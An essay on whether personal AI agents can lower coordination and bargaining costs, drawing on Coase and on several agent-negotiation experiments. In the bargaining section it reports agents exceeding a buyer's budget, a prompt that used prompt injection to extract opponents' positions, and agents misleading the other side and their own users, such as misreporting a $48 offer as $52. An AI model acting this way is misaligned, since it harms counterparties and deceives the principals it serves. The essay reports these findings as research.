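# Can AI agents acting for individuals lower the costs of coordination between people?

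## What are coordination costs, and what could a personal agent do about them?

Coordination costs are the time, money and attention that people who want to act together spend on finding one another, settling who does what, and checking that everyone does it. Some of these costs arise inside a company, a family or a club, where somebody has to plan and give instructions. Economists use the narrower term transaction costs for the costs of getting something done by agreement or through a market. A person who sells a car, rents out a room or hires a gardener has transaction costs on top of the price, mostly in time.

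Economists have studied coordination costs since the 1930s. Since 2025, several have asked whether AI systems, each working for one person, could do the searching and haggling that people now do themselves or skip because the result would not be worth the effort.

### Search, bargaining and enforcement

Transaction costs are usually divided by the stages of a deal. *The Problem of Externality* (Dahlman, 1979) starts with search costs, which arise because two parties have to find each other and learn what the other has to offer. A family with a broken boiler incurs them when it rings six plumbers to find out which are free this week and whether any of those are good. Bargaining costs come next, as the parties agree on terms. Two neighbours who both want a new fence can spend a month of evenings settling its height, the wood and who pays how much. Enforcement costs come last, and arise from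 making sure that promises are kept. A landlord incurs them by photographing every room before a tenant moves in and inspecting every room again at the end.

Dahlman went on to argue that all of these are really one cost, the resources people lose because they lack information. The family does not know which plumber is good, neither neighbour knows how much the other would pay, and the landlord does not know how careful the tenant is. Software can gather information quickly, but that helps only when the information is available. A plumber will tell anyone who asks which afternoons are free. The most a neighbour would pay for the fence is private information, and faster searching will not reveal it because the neighbour has good reason to keep it quiet and the other party cannot check it.

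### Why firms exist

The idea that using a market has costs goes back to the British economist Ronald Coase, who came to it through a puzzle about companies. As a student in London in 1931, he heard from his teacher Arnold Plant that competition, working through prices, did all the coordinating an economy needed. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) recalled wondering why, in that case, there were managers, whose whole job was to coordinate. He was also puzzled that Western economists thought Lenin's plan to run Russia as one big factory was impossible, when the West had planned factories of its own, some of them enormous.

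*The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) argues that firms exist because using the market has costs. Somebody has to find out the going rates and negotiate a separate contract for every exchange. Employment replaces those contracts with a single one, in which the worker accepts a wage and agrees to follow directions within certain limits. The employer can then order a worker to move from one department to another, whatever prices are doing. The saving is largest when the buyer of the work cannot yet say what the work will be, as when a shopkeeper hires an assistant in January without knowing what will need doing in June.

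Giving orders also has costs, so a firm lasts only as long as it coordinates its activities at lower cost than the market or a rival firm would. The line between firm and market can therefore move when the cost of using either one changes. Oliver Williamson and others later developed this point into a theory of what firms make and what they buy.

### Costless bargaining as a benchmark

Coase's other famous argument, in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), concerns neighbours who harm each other. In his example, a cattle-raiser's animals stray onto the farm next door. Crops sell for $1 a ton, and adding a third steer to the herd destroys another 3 tons a year. Coase didn't specify what the third steer is worth to its owner, so suppose it brings in $2 a year after all costs except the crop damage.

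If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, he won't keep a third steer that earns him $2 and does $3 of damage. If the law lets cattle roam, the farmer will pay him up to $3 to give up the steer and he will accept anything above $2, so they strike a bargain and he gives it up. If the steer earns $5 instead, he keeps it under either law. When he is liable, he pays the $3, and when he isn't, he turns down the farmer's best offer of $3. The law determines who pays whom, but the herd is the same size either way.

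The economist George Stigler named this result the Coase theorem. In a history of the idea, Medema (2020) separated two claims. The first is that if people are rational and transacting costs nothing, resources go to an efficient use whoever holds the rights at the start, where "efficient" means that no further bargain could help one party without hurting another. The second is that the outcome is the same whoever starts with the rights. This also requires, roughly, that people's wealth does not affect how much they would pay for the thing in dispute. A tenant might refuse $5,000 to give up her right to a quiet night but be unable to raise $500 to buy that right from a noisy neighbour. The music then stops if she starts with the right and continues if the neighbour does, and both outcomes are efficient.

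The theorem also needs clear rights, because nobody can sell a right until the law has settled who owns it. Above all, it needs bargaining to be costless. In the 1960 article, Coase called this "a very unrealistic assumption" and listed the work that a real transaction takes, from finding the other party and telling them what is on offer to checking that they keep their word. These costs are often high enough to prevent a bargain, and then the law's initial allocation of rights stands, whether or not it is a good one. For example, when factory smoke drifts over a whole town, no one can bring all the residents together to negotiate with the owner. In his Nobel lecture, Coase described the theorem as a "stepping stone" towards the study of economies with transaction costs.

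Costless bargaining is an idealization in economics, like a frictionless surface in physics. The basic statement of the Coase theorem also leaves open whether costless bargaining would reach the efficient result when each side can hide what it knows.

### A used book

If a used book is worth $12 to a buyer and $4 to its owner, selling it creates $8 of value before coordination costs. Economists call this value the gains from trade, or the surplus. The price determines only how the two split it: at $8 each gains $4, and at $11 the owner gains $7 and the buyer $1.

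Suppose a book is worth $8 more to a buyer than to its owner. To sell it, somebody has to photograph it, write the listing, answer messages and go to the post office. If this takes $10 worth of the two people's time, no price leaves both of them better off, and the book goes unsold. If an agent does the arranging for $2, the sale goes ahead and leaves them $6 to share.

Dahlman would say that leaving the book unsold was the right decision at the time, because the trade would have meant spending $10 to gain $8. He compared economists who measure the real world against one without transaction costs to someone who complains that apples are not free. Leaving a trade unmade is wasteful only if a cheaper way of trading really exists, so the case for agents depends on what they cost in practice, including their mistakes and the time people spend checking them. The two people in the example spent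 nothing on transacting before they had the agent, because they did not trade, and they spend $2 with it. Total spending on deals can rise even as each deal gets cheaper, so the useful measure is the cost of each agreement.

### What a personal agent is, and the hope for it

An AI agent is software that takes an instruction in ordinary language and carries out the steps by itself, such as searching websites, writing to people or making a payment. The person or organisation it works for is its principal. A personal agent is an AI agent that searches, negotiates or commits on behalf of one individual. A shop's chatbot may sound just as helpful, but its principal is the shop. In a programme thesis for ARIA, a British research funding agency, Obadia (2026) imagined a world of such personal agents as people's "faithful representatives", each holding the private information of the person it represents.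 Faithfulness is an aim here, and evidence is needed to judge whether a given product meets it.

The fullest statement of the optimistic view is *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter that Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues presented at a workshop in September 2025. They start from Coase's point that transaction costs shape much of how people organise firms and markets, and add that these costs are "often costs of human labor". People have to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance, and an AI agent could potentially do these tasks for very little. In slides with the same title, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) broke an ordinary purchase into such tasks, from working out what the buyer wants to handling disputes and returns.

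Agents should take over work that people or their brokers already do, and they should also lead people to attempt things that weren't worth the effort before, such as the used book. Shahidi and colleagues also expect haggling to change. Standard models of bargaining assume that people are in a hurry because their time is scarce, but an agent is limited only by computing power. It could start negotiating with many owners at once in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027. Shahidi and colleagues (2026) updated the chapter in August, and their summary keeps both the thesis and its warnings about crowded markets and deliberately confusing prices.

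In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a comment on the chapter, Rothschild thinks the largest returns might eventually come from very large numbers of tiny deals, some worth less than a cent, that no human would bother to make. He also distinguishes assisting from transacting. An agent's errors do more harm when it buys a copy of a book for its user, which commits her, than when it shows her three copies and lets her choose.

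How far the argument applies depends on how much of the cost is labour. Some of that effort is not even a cost. The slides mention an essay by the novelist Kurt Vonnegut about going out to buy envelopes, an errand he plainly enjoyed. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, raised a more serious difficulty. Agents could draft a 20,000-page contract that covers more situations than any person could follow, but someone still has to sign it, and Bryan asked whether people should be liable for terms they cannot read. The other side also needs to know that an agent represents the person it names. Law and custom have to settle both questions, and Bryan expected them to lag the technology, perhaps by many years, much as farms in 1885 could soon replace gas lamps with electric ones but waited decades for the full benefit of pumps and tractors. If he is right, search costs should fall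 first and enforcement costs last.

### Fighting over the same gain

Even without those obstacles, some of what agents do might create no value. Finding a buyer for the book creates value, but talking the price down from $8 to $6 only moves $2 from the owner to the buyer.

Coase's farm example includes a payment of this kind. Growing a crop on one strip of land would cost $11 and bring in $10, so the farmer would normally leave it bare. But cattle would trample anything planted there, and if the cattle-raiser is liable, he would owe the farmer $10 for the crop. He would rather pay the farmer not to plant. Coase wrote that the amount he pays depends on how shrewdly each of them bargains and does not affect the herd or the harvest. Coase could set such manoeuvres aside because he had assumed that bargaining was free. When it isn't, the effort each side puts into getting a bigger share reduces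 the total they have to divide.

In the book example, suppose the buyer and owner each pay $1 for an agent, agree on a price of $8 and are each left with a gain of $3. The buyer then spends another dollar on a better agent, which gets the price down to $6, so her gain rises to $4 and the owner's falls to $1. The owner then upgrades too, the price returns to $8, and each gains only $2. Both acted sensibly at every step, but they have spent half of the trade's $8 total gain on agents.

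*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) raises the possibility of something worse. Bargaining theory has long held that you can do better by sending a delegate who is less desperate for a deal than you are. The choice of temperaments is limited with human delegates, but people can in theory give an AI agent any preferences they like, so they might compete to have the toughest agent before talks begin. If the buyer's agent will never go above $6 and the owner's will never go below $10, there is no sale and the whole $8 is lost. Hadfield and Koh present this as a risk for economists to model and have no measurements of it. The slides by Horton and colleagues, who are more optimistic, also include a scenario called "Robot Ripoff Hell", which features an arms race for the better agent.

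How much harm an arms race does depends on what would have happened without the agents. If the book would have gone unsold, the two people are together still $4 better off after the upgrades. If they would have traded easily anyway, the upgrades have wasted half of their $8 gain. The overall effect therefore depends largely on whether agents mostly bring about new agreements or mostly argue over ones people would have reached without them.

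### Three tests

Judging a personal agent takes three tests, and a good result on one of them says little about the others.

- **Are costs lower?** The count has to include everybody's costs. Shahidi and colleagues give the case of job applicants who use AI to write tailored letters for almost nothing, while the employers spend longer sorting through them. The right comparison, as Rothschild argued, is with what real people manage, since people also search badly and misjudge what they want.
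- **Are total gains larger?** They grow when agreements happen that would not have happened otherwise, or when people end up with partners and terms that suit them better. A lower price for one side is no evidence of either.
- **Who receives the gains?** With agents at $1 each, a price of $5 for the book gives the buyer $6 and the owner nothing, and a price of $11 does the reverse. Costs and total gains are identical in the two sales.

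## Can an agent learn what a person wants and find the right partner?

Agents help far more with looking through options than with knowing what to look for. Suppose a woman wants to rent a flat in a city with 4,000 listings. Her agent can read all of them before she has finished three, and can do so again every morning. She asks for two bedrooms, a rent under $1,600 and a short walk to a station, and 90 flats fit. She visits one and dislikes it at once because the living room faces a wall. She hadn't thought to mention the view because every flat she has lived in had one.

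Dahlman traced all transaction costs to missing information. In the fence example, the neighbour had a reason to hide the highest amount they would pay. Here nobody is hiding anything, and the woman would gladly tell her agent everything that matters to her, but she can't.

### Things people leave out and things agents misread

An agent can misunderstand what a person wants because the person does not state all their preferences, which is a failure of articulation. A woman looking for a flat may not have thought about the view, may not know what she thinks of a north-facing kitchen until she stands in one, or may get bored after the tenth question. In a failure of inference, the person gives the agent enough information, but the agent draws the wrong conclusion. For example, if she mentions that she works nights and the agent proposes a flat above a primary school, it has failed to infer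 that she needs quiet during the day.

These failures have different remedies. A more capable model should make fewer errors of inference because it interprets the same words better. But if a preference left no trace in anything she told it, the model can do little more than guess that she wants what similar people want. To learn that preference, the agent has to ask more questions or show her some flats and watch how she reacts. People usually find it easier to react to options than to list what they want. Liang (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, points out that people know they feel more at home in one house than in another even when they would struggle to explain why.

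### Ten books and a five-minute chat

In *Project Swap* (24 September 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to measure how much an agent learns from a short conversation. The project was a more controlled sequel to *Project Deal*, an earlier market in which Claude agents traded on behalf of Anthropic employees. This time, employees in six offices each brought in a book they wanted to give away, and Claude talked briefly with each of them about their taste in books. An agent running on Claude then offered the person's book to the other agents on a shared trading floor and bargained for one in return. Anthropic wanted everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy reading over the summer.

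The participants also ranked ten books by how interested they were in each, and Anthropic used these rankings to score the agents. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs of books.

Ten books make 45 pairs, and the agent gets a pair right when it ranks the two books in the same order as the person does. An agent that scores 61% gets about 27 pairs right. Random ordering would average 22 or 23, so the chat added about five correct pairs out of the 22 or so that guessing gets wrong.

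Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation, which seems fair. But the agent still picks the wrong book in nearly two comparisons out of five. The score also doesn't measure how much those mistakes matter. Mixing up someone's first and second choices does little harm, while mixing up their first and tenth could leave them with a book they never open. The score is informative only as an average over many people, because for a single person a random shuffle gets 27 or more pairs right about one time in four.

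People can give a full ranking of ten books, as the participants did. But sorting ten books by asking a person to choose between two at a time can take 22 questions, and sorting a thousand takes more than 8,000. For long lists, an agent has to work out most of a person's preferences from a few answers.

The agents traded well, but Anthropic found that the market fell short of its potential mainly because the agents knew so little about the people they represented. The 61% figure doesn't show whether people had left things out or the agents had misread them, because it combines the two. One way to separate these causes would be to give the same chats to several models and compare their rankings, since any improvement would have to come from better inference.

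Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and different instructions. The model an agent ran on affected its negotiating results more than its instructions did. Still, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the *Financial Times*, agents told to be tough and unsparing did slightly better than the rest. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately took books lower on their person's list so that every agent could get one.

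A ranking of ten books isn't enough to tell whether those cooperative agents represented their people well. Some employees would happily take their fourth choice so that a colleague didn't leave with nothing, and others would be annoyed that their agent had done this. The setting was also friendly, with colleagues swapping books they had already decided to give away. People buying a house from a stranger might be less open with an agent and would mind its mistakes more.

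Asking more questions would help, but it uses up time the agent is meant to save. The used book from the previous section created $8 of value, and an agent arranged the sale for $2. Suppose the buyer's agent first needs to chat with her for five minutes, and her time is worth $24 an hour. The chat costs another $2, which leaves $4 of the gain. If the agent remembers her answers and uses them for twenty books, the chat costs 10 cents a book. Learning someone's preferences is therefore most worthwhile when they make many similar choices through the same agent. Developers still don't know how many questions an agent should ask. 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) reported, citing a person familiar with the work, that Anthropic is weighing how often an agent should check back with its user during a negotiation.

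### When many things matter at once

Choosing a flatmate, a therapist or a business partner is harder than choosing a book. Liang models the search for such a partner mathematically. The model compares meeting a few people in person with having AI copies of people, which Liang calls clones, meet each other in very large numbers.

Liang represents each person as a point in a space with one dimension for each attribute, such as punctuality, sense of humour or closeness to family. The searcher is at the centre, everyone else is at a random point within a distance of 1, and closer matches are better. Someone who searches in person meets a few people, sees each of them accurately and picks the closest. On the AI platform, each person has a clone, whose position is the person's true position plus a random error on every attribute. The platform pairs the searcher with the person whose clone is closest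 to the searcher's own, but the two people may be further apart than their clones.

With a single attribute, the closest of *m* people met in person is on average 1/(*m* + 1) away, which is a half for one meeting, a third for two and an eighteenth for seventeen. The platform can't reduce the distance to zero even with unlimited candidates, because two clones can match perfectly when their errors cancel out a real difference between the people. If the typical error is 0.05, seventeen meetings in person give a better match on average than a platform of any size. But seventeen first dates take a lot of time, so with one attribute the platform still looks worthwhile.

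The platform loses its advantage as attributes are added. With one attribute, half of all candidates are within a distance of 0.5 of the searcher. With two it is a quarter, and with ten it is fewer than one in a thousand. Almost everyone is then near the outer edge and about equally unsuitable. The differences between candidates become so small that the clones' errors outweigh them, and the platform's choice is hardly better than a stranger picked at random. Liang proves that with enough attributes, meeting two people and choosing the better one beats a platform with unlimited candidates. In a simulation with 10,000 candidates, the platform did better when there were few attributes, but meeting two people overtook it at about 150 attributes.

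The theorem is striking, but I think two features of the model limit what it tells us about real agents.

At 150 attributes, Liang's formulas put a single random stranger 0.993 away on average and the better of two strangers 0.990 away. Meeting two people is therefore only slightly better than searching a pool of simulated clones, and neither method finds anyone suitable. The model also keeps the error on each attribute the same as attributes are added, while the real differences between people on each one shrink to fit inside the same space. At 150 attributes, people typically differ from the average by about 0.08 on each attribute, and the clones are typically wrong by about 0.22. If the errors were small to begin with and shrank along with the differences, searching a large enough pool would again be better than meeting two people.

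Accuracy therefore matters more than the number of candidates. Liang reaches the same conclusion with a different argument: a larger pool can improve the match only up to a limit, while better clones can keep improving it. The number of separate things a choice depends on also matters. Most people choose a flight by price, departure time and number of stops, which an agent can handle easily. Liang cites studies that tried to predict from a wide range of attributes whether two people would suit each other, and their results suggest that compatibility can't be reduced to a few core traits.

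*Who are you?* (2026) describes how researchers build clones from interviews, surveys, or a person's public speech and writing. The researchers then give the person and the clone the same questionnaire or economic game and compare their answers. Peng and colleagues did this in 19 pre-registered studies, fixing their methods before collecting the data. The correlation between people's answers and their clones' averaged only about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This is a harder test than most agents would face, because an agent choosing books, for example, doesn't need to imitate its owner on every subject.

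Peng and colleagues also found that the clones were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. Liang's model shows why this could matter. Suppose a platform has a lot of data about half of its members and little about the rest, and both halves are equally suitable on average. The platform will choose someone from the well-documented half more than half the time, and the probability approaches 1 as the number of attributes grows. This happens because, when there are many attributes, errors in a suitable person's clone almost always make that person look less suitable. People who keep their data private would therefore get fewer matches even if they were equally good partners.

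### Long lists and fast replies

Liang's platform at least compares every candidate, but an actual agent might stop early. Microsoft researchers built a simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), where they could watch for this. Agents for consumers search for businesses, question them, sometimes negotiate, and pay, while other agents respond on behalf of the businesses. The consumers and businesses are synthetic, so the researchers can compare the deals that agents reach with the best ones available.

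When the search results were ideal, the strongest models came close to the best possible outcome. They did much worse as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first proposal it received, so replying quickly gave 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer.

That bias can cancel the benefit of easier searching. Suppose three equally good plumbers quote $180, $150 and $120 for a boiler repair, and their replies arrive in random order. An agent that takes the first reply pays $150 on average, which is what the family would have paid by ringing one plumber at random. The plumbers also learn that answering quickly wins them jobs and that cutting the price gains them little. The software around an agent could reduce the problem by holding all replies until a deadline and then showing them to the agent in random order, though the agent would still have to compare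 a long list properly.

Those tests used 2025 models. Agents traded well in Project Swap about a year later, which is encouraging, but the results are only loosely comparable because those agents swapped books with one another rather than choosing among competing businesses.

### When both sides have to choose

A book can't turn down its new owner, but an employer can turn down an applicant. Liang's model leaves this out, and so does any search in which only one side's preferences count. The mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a solution in 1962, which economists call deferred acceptance. It starts from rankings by both sides. Take three applicants, Ana, Ben and Chloe, and three posts, at a school, a clinic and a library:

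| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | School | Clinic | Library |
| Ben | School | Library | Clinic |
| Chloe | Clinic | School | Library |
| School | Chloe | Ben | Ana |
| Clinic | Ana | Chloe | Ben |
| Library | Ben | Ana | Chloe |

Applicants apply to their favourite post, and each post provisionally keeps the best applicant it has seen so far.

1. Ana and Ben apply to the school, and Chloe applies to the clinic. The school keeps Ben and rejects Ana. The clinic keeps Chloe for now.
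2. Ana applies to the clinic, which prefers her to Chloe and so rejects Chloe.
3. Chloe applies to the school, which prefers her to Ben and so rejects Ben.
4. Ben applies to the library, which has no one else and keeps him. Nobody is left without a post, so the provisional places become final.

Ana gets the clinic, Ben the library and Chloe the school. Each would rather have another post, but the employer offering it prefers the person it already has. Gale and Shapley called such a result stable, because no applicant and employer both prefer each other to their current matches. The rules are also incentive compatible for the applicants, meaning that none of them can do better by submitting a false ranking.

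American hospitals have filled posts for newly qualified doctors through a clearing house of this kind since the 1950s. A computer can run the procedure in almost no time, but the rankings take much longer to produce. Doctors spend months on interviews before they can submit theirs, and few people would do that to find a piano teacher or a carer for a parent. If agents could supply the rankings from what they know about each person, procedures like this could spread to many matches that people now make through chance and acquaintances. Agents could also make applying so easy that employers receive more applications than they can handle, but a central procedure needs only one list from each person.

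The rankings would have to be right, though. Suppose Ana's agent correctly ranks the school first but wrongly puts the library above the clinic. After the school rejects her, the agent applies to the library, which keeps her, and the procedure ends. Ben has the school, Chloe has the clinic and Ana has her last choice. The result isn't stable, because Ana and the clinic would both rather have each other. Her agent ordered two of her three pairs of options correctly, or 67%, which is better than the average in Project Swap.

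At that point, however, the agent can ask Ana instead of guessing. Deferred acceptance moves one application at a time, so the agent needs to know only where she wants to apply next. It could wait until the school turns her down, then ask whether she prefers the clinic or the library. If she has never seen either, she can first spend an afternoon visiting both.

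## How well do agents bargain for the people they represent?

Deferred acceptance involves no money, so there is nothing to negotiate once people have submitted their rankings. Most deals between strangers have a price, so an agent has to work out how far the other side will move without revealing how far its own principal would. Researchers have tested this repeatedly since 2025, mostly by having agents bargain with one another, and the agents usually reach a deal. It is harder to tell whether these deals are better than the ones people would have made for themselves, because few of the experiments compare the two.

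### A week of trading in San Francisco

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell for them in an experiment called Project Deal. Anthropic published the results in April 2026. Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might like to buy, the prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. Anthropic gave everyone a budget of $100 and paid it out afterwards as a gift card, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

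The agents traded for a week in Slack, a workplace chat program. Software called on them in random order, and on its turn an agent could list an item, bid on someone else's or close a deal. The agents bought without asking for approval, and nobody could intervene once trading had begun. They closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. The colleagues then met to hand over the goods, and one received the same model of snowboard he already owned.

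Even if every interview had taken the full ten minutes, the participants would have spent less than four minutes talking per deal. This excludes the computing, the work of setting up the market, and the handover, which was easy because they all worked in the same office. When asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic also compared two of its models without telling the participants. It ran four copies of the market in parallel, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants actually exchanged goods based on only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, and they didn't learn which it was until they had answered a survey about all four.

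People did better with Opus than with Haiku, completing about two more deals on average. An Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying it, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic warns that the price effects may be overestimated if Opus agents were also better at spotting good opportunities. The average participant took part in five or six deals, so a loss of about $2.50 on each would total roughly $14.

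The two extra deals look more valuable than the better prices, but they may not have added to the total number of deals. The all-Opus market that counted produced 186 of the four markets' 782 deals. The other three averaged 199, even though in two of them every agent had an even chance of running on Haiku, the weaker model. The comparison is rough because the number of deals also varies by chance, but it suggests that Haiku agents would otherwise have made some of the Opus agents' extra deals.

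The people with weaker agents don't seem to have noticed the difference. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that the deal favored neither side. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the two mixed markets and Haiku in the other. When they ranked their results, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so a larger group might have shown some awareness of the difference. It can't have been obvious, though, because the participants could see their results from all four markets when they ranked them.

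Project Deal is weak evidence about trade between strangers. The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the agents. They were spending money the company had given them on cheap goods, and they had little reason to trick a colleague's agent. Anthropic also didn't run a market in which the same people bargained for themselves, so nobody knows how many of the 186 deals they would have made through an office noticeboard, or at what prices.

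### When a strong agent meets a weak one

Other researchers had already found that the stronger model tends to get the better price. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over 50 products, chosen at random from a set of 100 real ones that included electronics, cars and houses. Both agents knew the list price. The seller's agent also had an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget set at one of five levels. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, as the strong agent, replaced it on one side with a weaker model, and compared prices across the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed.

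| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average price compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen 7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen 14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 14.1% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 7B | 7.6% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 14B | 6.9% lower |

Sellers lost far more than buyers did from having a weak agent. One likely reason is that two strong agents settled only about 6% below the list price, so a buyer with a weak agent had little discount to lose, while a seller with one could end up selling at wholesale cost. Buyers with weak agents still overpaid by nearly $30,000 on average, a loss of 2%, because the products included houses and the average price was about $1.4 million. The few most expensive products dominate these averages.

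Some of the weaker agents also broke their instructions by agreeing to prices above the buyer's budget. Qwen 7B did so in nearly 12% of cases and GPT-3.5 in about 6%. Agents with more to spend bargained less hard, and their average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Some agents told the seller their budget, and the seller then asked for that amount even when it was above the list price. People who tell an agent how much money they have may therefore pay more.

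Newer models have mostly stopped making such blunders. Chen Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer who knew how strong demand would be negotiated a quantity and a payment with a seller who didn't. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the largest gain any contract could have created. Agents on the cheapest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for each company's best model.

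The agents took about three rounds of offers, while in theory perfectly calculating bargainers would have needed 1.25. If each round of delay reduces what the parties get from a deal, this slowness wasted between 21% and 34% of the possible gain. Liang and Xu use that assumption as a stress test. Two agents can exchange three rounds of offers in minutes, so in most consumer deals the loss would be close to nothing.

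Their results on how the two sides split the gain are less clear-cut than Project Deal's. When both agents ran on the same company's models, the buyer got an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen's best model created as much value as its rivals' best, but it kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to agents from other companies. Within one family, the stronger model did better. Replacing a buyer on GPT-5.2 with one on the smaller GPT-5-mini, against the same seller, cut the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%. So the most capable agent doesn't necessarily get its principal the best price, and a person choosing between companies would need to know how each agent does against the agents it is likely to meet.

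Over a wider range of models, more capable agents do tend to win a larger share. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested more than 30 models in over 5,000 games in which agents divided items, negotiated treaties or agreed on a shared budget. With more capable agents, the total gain came closer to the maximum, but the stronger agents also took more from the weaker ones. The weaker side can therefore end up worse off even when the total gain grows. Suppose a better agent on one side raises the total gain from $8 to $10 but cuts the other side's share from a half to a third. The other side then gets $3.33 instead of $4.

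### Does it matter what people tell their agents?

In Project Deal, participants' instructions on how to bargain seemed to make little difference. One participant wanted to come across as nice to his colleagues, and another told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and pick out the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Their agents were not significantly more likely to sell an item, and they didn't pay less when buying. They sold items for about $6 more each, but those people had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for that, the difference shrank to about $1, which could easily be chance. In Project Swap, too, the model mattered more than the instructions.

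*Agentic Interactions*, by Imas, Lee and Misra, found nearly the opposite. Participants wrote a "strategic playbook" for an agent that would bargain over a used Toyota Camry, once as the buyer and once as the seller. The seller could always trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so any price in between left both better off. Participants could test their playbooks in simulation as often as they liked, and their bonuses grew with their agents' gains. The wording of the playbooks accounted for about 63% of the variation in results. The writers' personal characteristics, such as gender and personality, accounted for about 17%, although the agents had no information about them. Better models made little difference.

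Imas and colleagues also had people haggle over the same car themselves. According to the summary of *Agentic Interactions* (2026), results varied at least as much between agents as between people, though economists might have expected everyone's agent to bargain about equally well. Imas and colleagues call the skill of getting an agent to pursue your goals "machine fluency" and see it as a possible new source of inequality.

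Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, tested instructions on a much larger scale. They held a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for agents, which then held about 180,000 negotiations with each other over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The researchers scored each prompt for warmth and dominance. Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned less than the others and dominant agents earned more. Dominant agents lost much of that advantage because their talks broke down more often. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, quotes one of the researchers, Jared Curhan, who suspects that warmth matters less when one side has no alternative.

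These findings conflict less than they seem to. If tough agents get more from each deal but make fewer deals, an average over all their bargaining can easily show no effect, and with only 69 people Anthropic could have missed a modest effect. Project Deal was also an open market, where a seller who met a stubborn bid could turn to another buyer, while each pair in the Camry experiment could deal only with each other.

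The studies also define instructions differently. An asking price is probably the most important instruction a seller gives, and in Anthropic's analysis, telling an agent to be tough added little once the price was set. Liang and Xu found that patience also mattered. They told both agents how much each round of delay would cost each of them, and these settings explained 90% of the differences the experiment was designed to produce in how the two sides split the gain. A principal can set an agent's patience for free by telling it to bargain as if it were in no hurry. This helps only the first side to do it, and a later section covers the trap that results when both do.

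The effort people put into instructing their agents also matters. In an early analysis of about 120,000 negotiations, the prompt with the best all-round results made its agent prepare before bargaining by ranking its goals, setting a walk-away price and thinking through what the other side wanted. That agent reached a deal 81% of the time and was in the top 1% for the total value it created. The Project Deal participants had only a short chat with Claude and no chance to practise. Their agents had to rely on whatever bargaining method the model already had, which would explain why the choice of model mattered much more there than in the Camry experiment.

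The prompt that claimed the most value for its own side used prompt injection, which means slipping commands into a message so that the other side's agent obeys them. This got its opponents to reveal their bargaining positions, and they rated the experience among the worst in the competition.

People can also instruct their agents during the bargaining, which Project Deal did not allow. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models. Some agents worked from a fixed description of their user, while others could consult a user played by another AI model. Agents that could consult a user got 13.7% more on average. The gain was about half as large when they talked to the user only at the start, and there was no gain when the user always replied with something like "I'll leave it to you".

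The gain from having a user involved was about 36% in one price-haggling game and about 26% when agents split $100, but only about 12% when they bargained over a bicycle and 1% over a used car. It was close to zero in two games where agents divided several goods that each side valued differently. Agents could have found trades that suited both sides in those games, but having a user didn't help them do it. Much of the benefit therefore looks like money taken from an opponent whose own user was absent. If all users supervised their agents, much of it might cancel out, and everyone would have spent more time on the deal.

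The agents also behaved worse when a user was present. They made false or misleading statements to the other side about twice as often, and in 14.3% of games they misled or pressured their own user, for example by reporting an offer of $52 when the offer was $48. These lapses didn't improve the results, so a user who looks only at the final price would miss them.

### Cheaper deals and better deals

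The evidence is fairly good that agents can reach deals with little human effort. In Project Deal, agents made 186 exchanges after a short interview with each person, and Liang and Xu's agents almost always reached agreement. Neither experiment measured everything a deal requires, including computing and the time people would need to check an agent's work, but the total would have to be very large to cancel out the savings.

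To show that agents reach better deals, a study has to compare them with people doing the same task and count both sides' gains, because a better price for one side comes at the other's expense.

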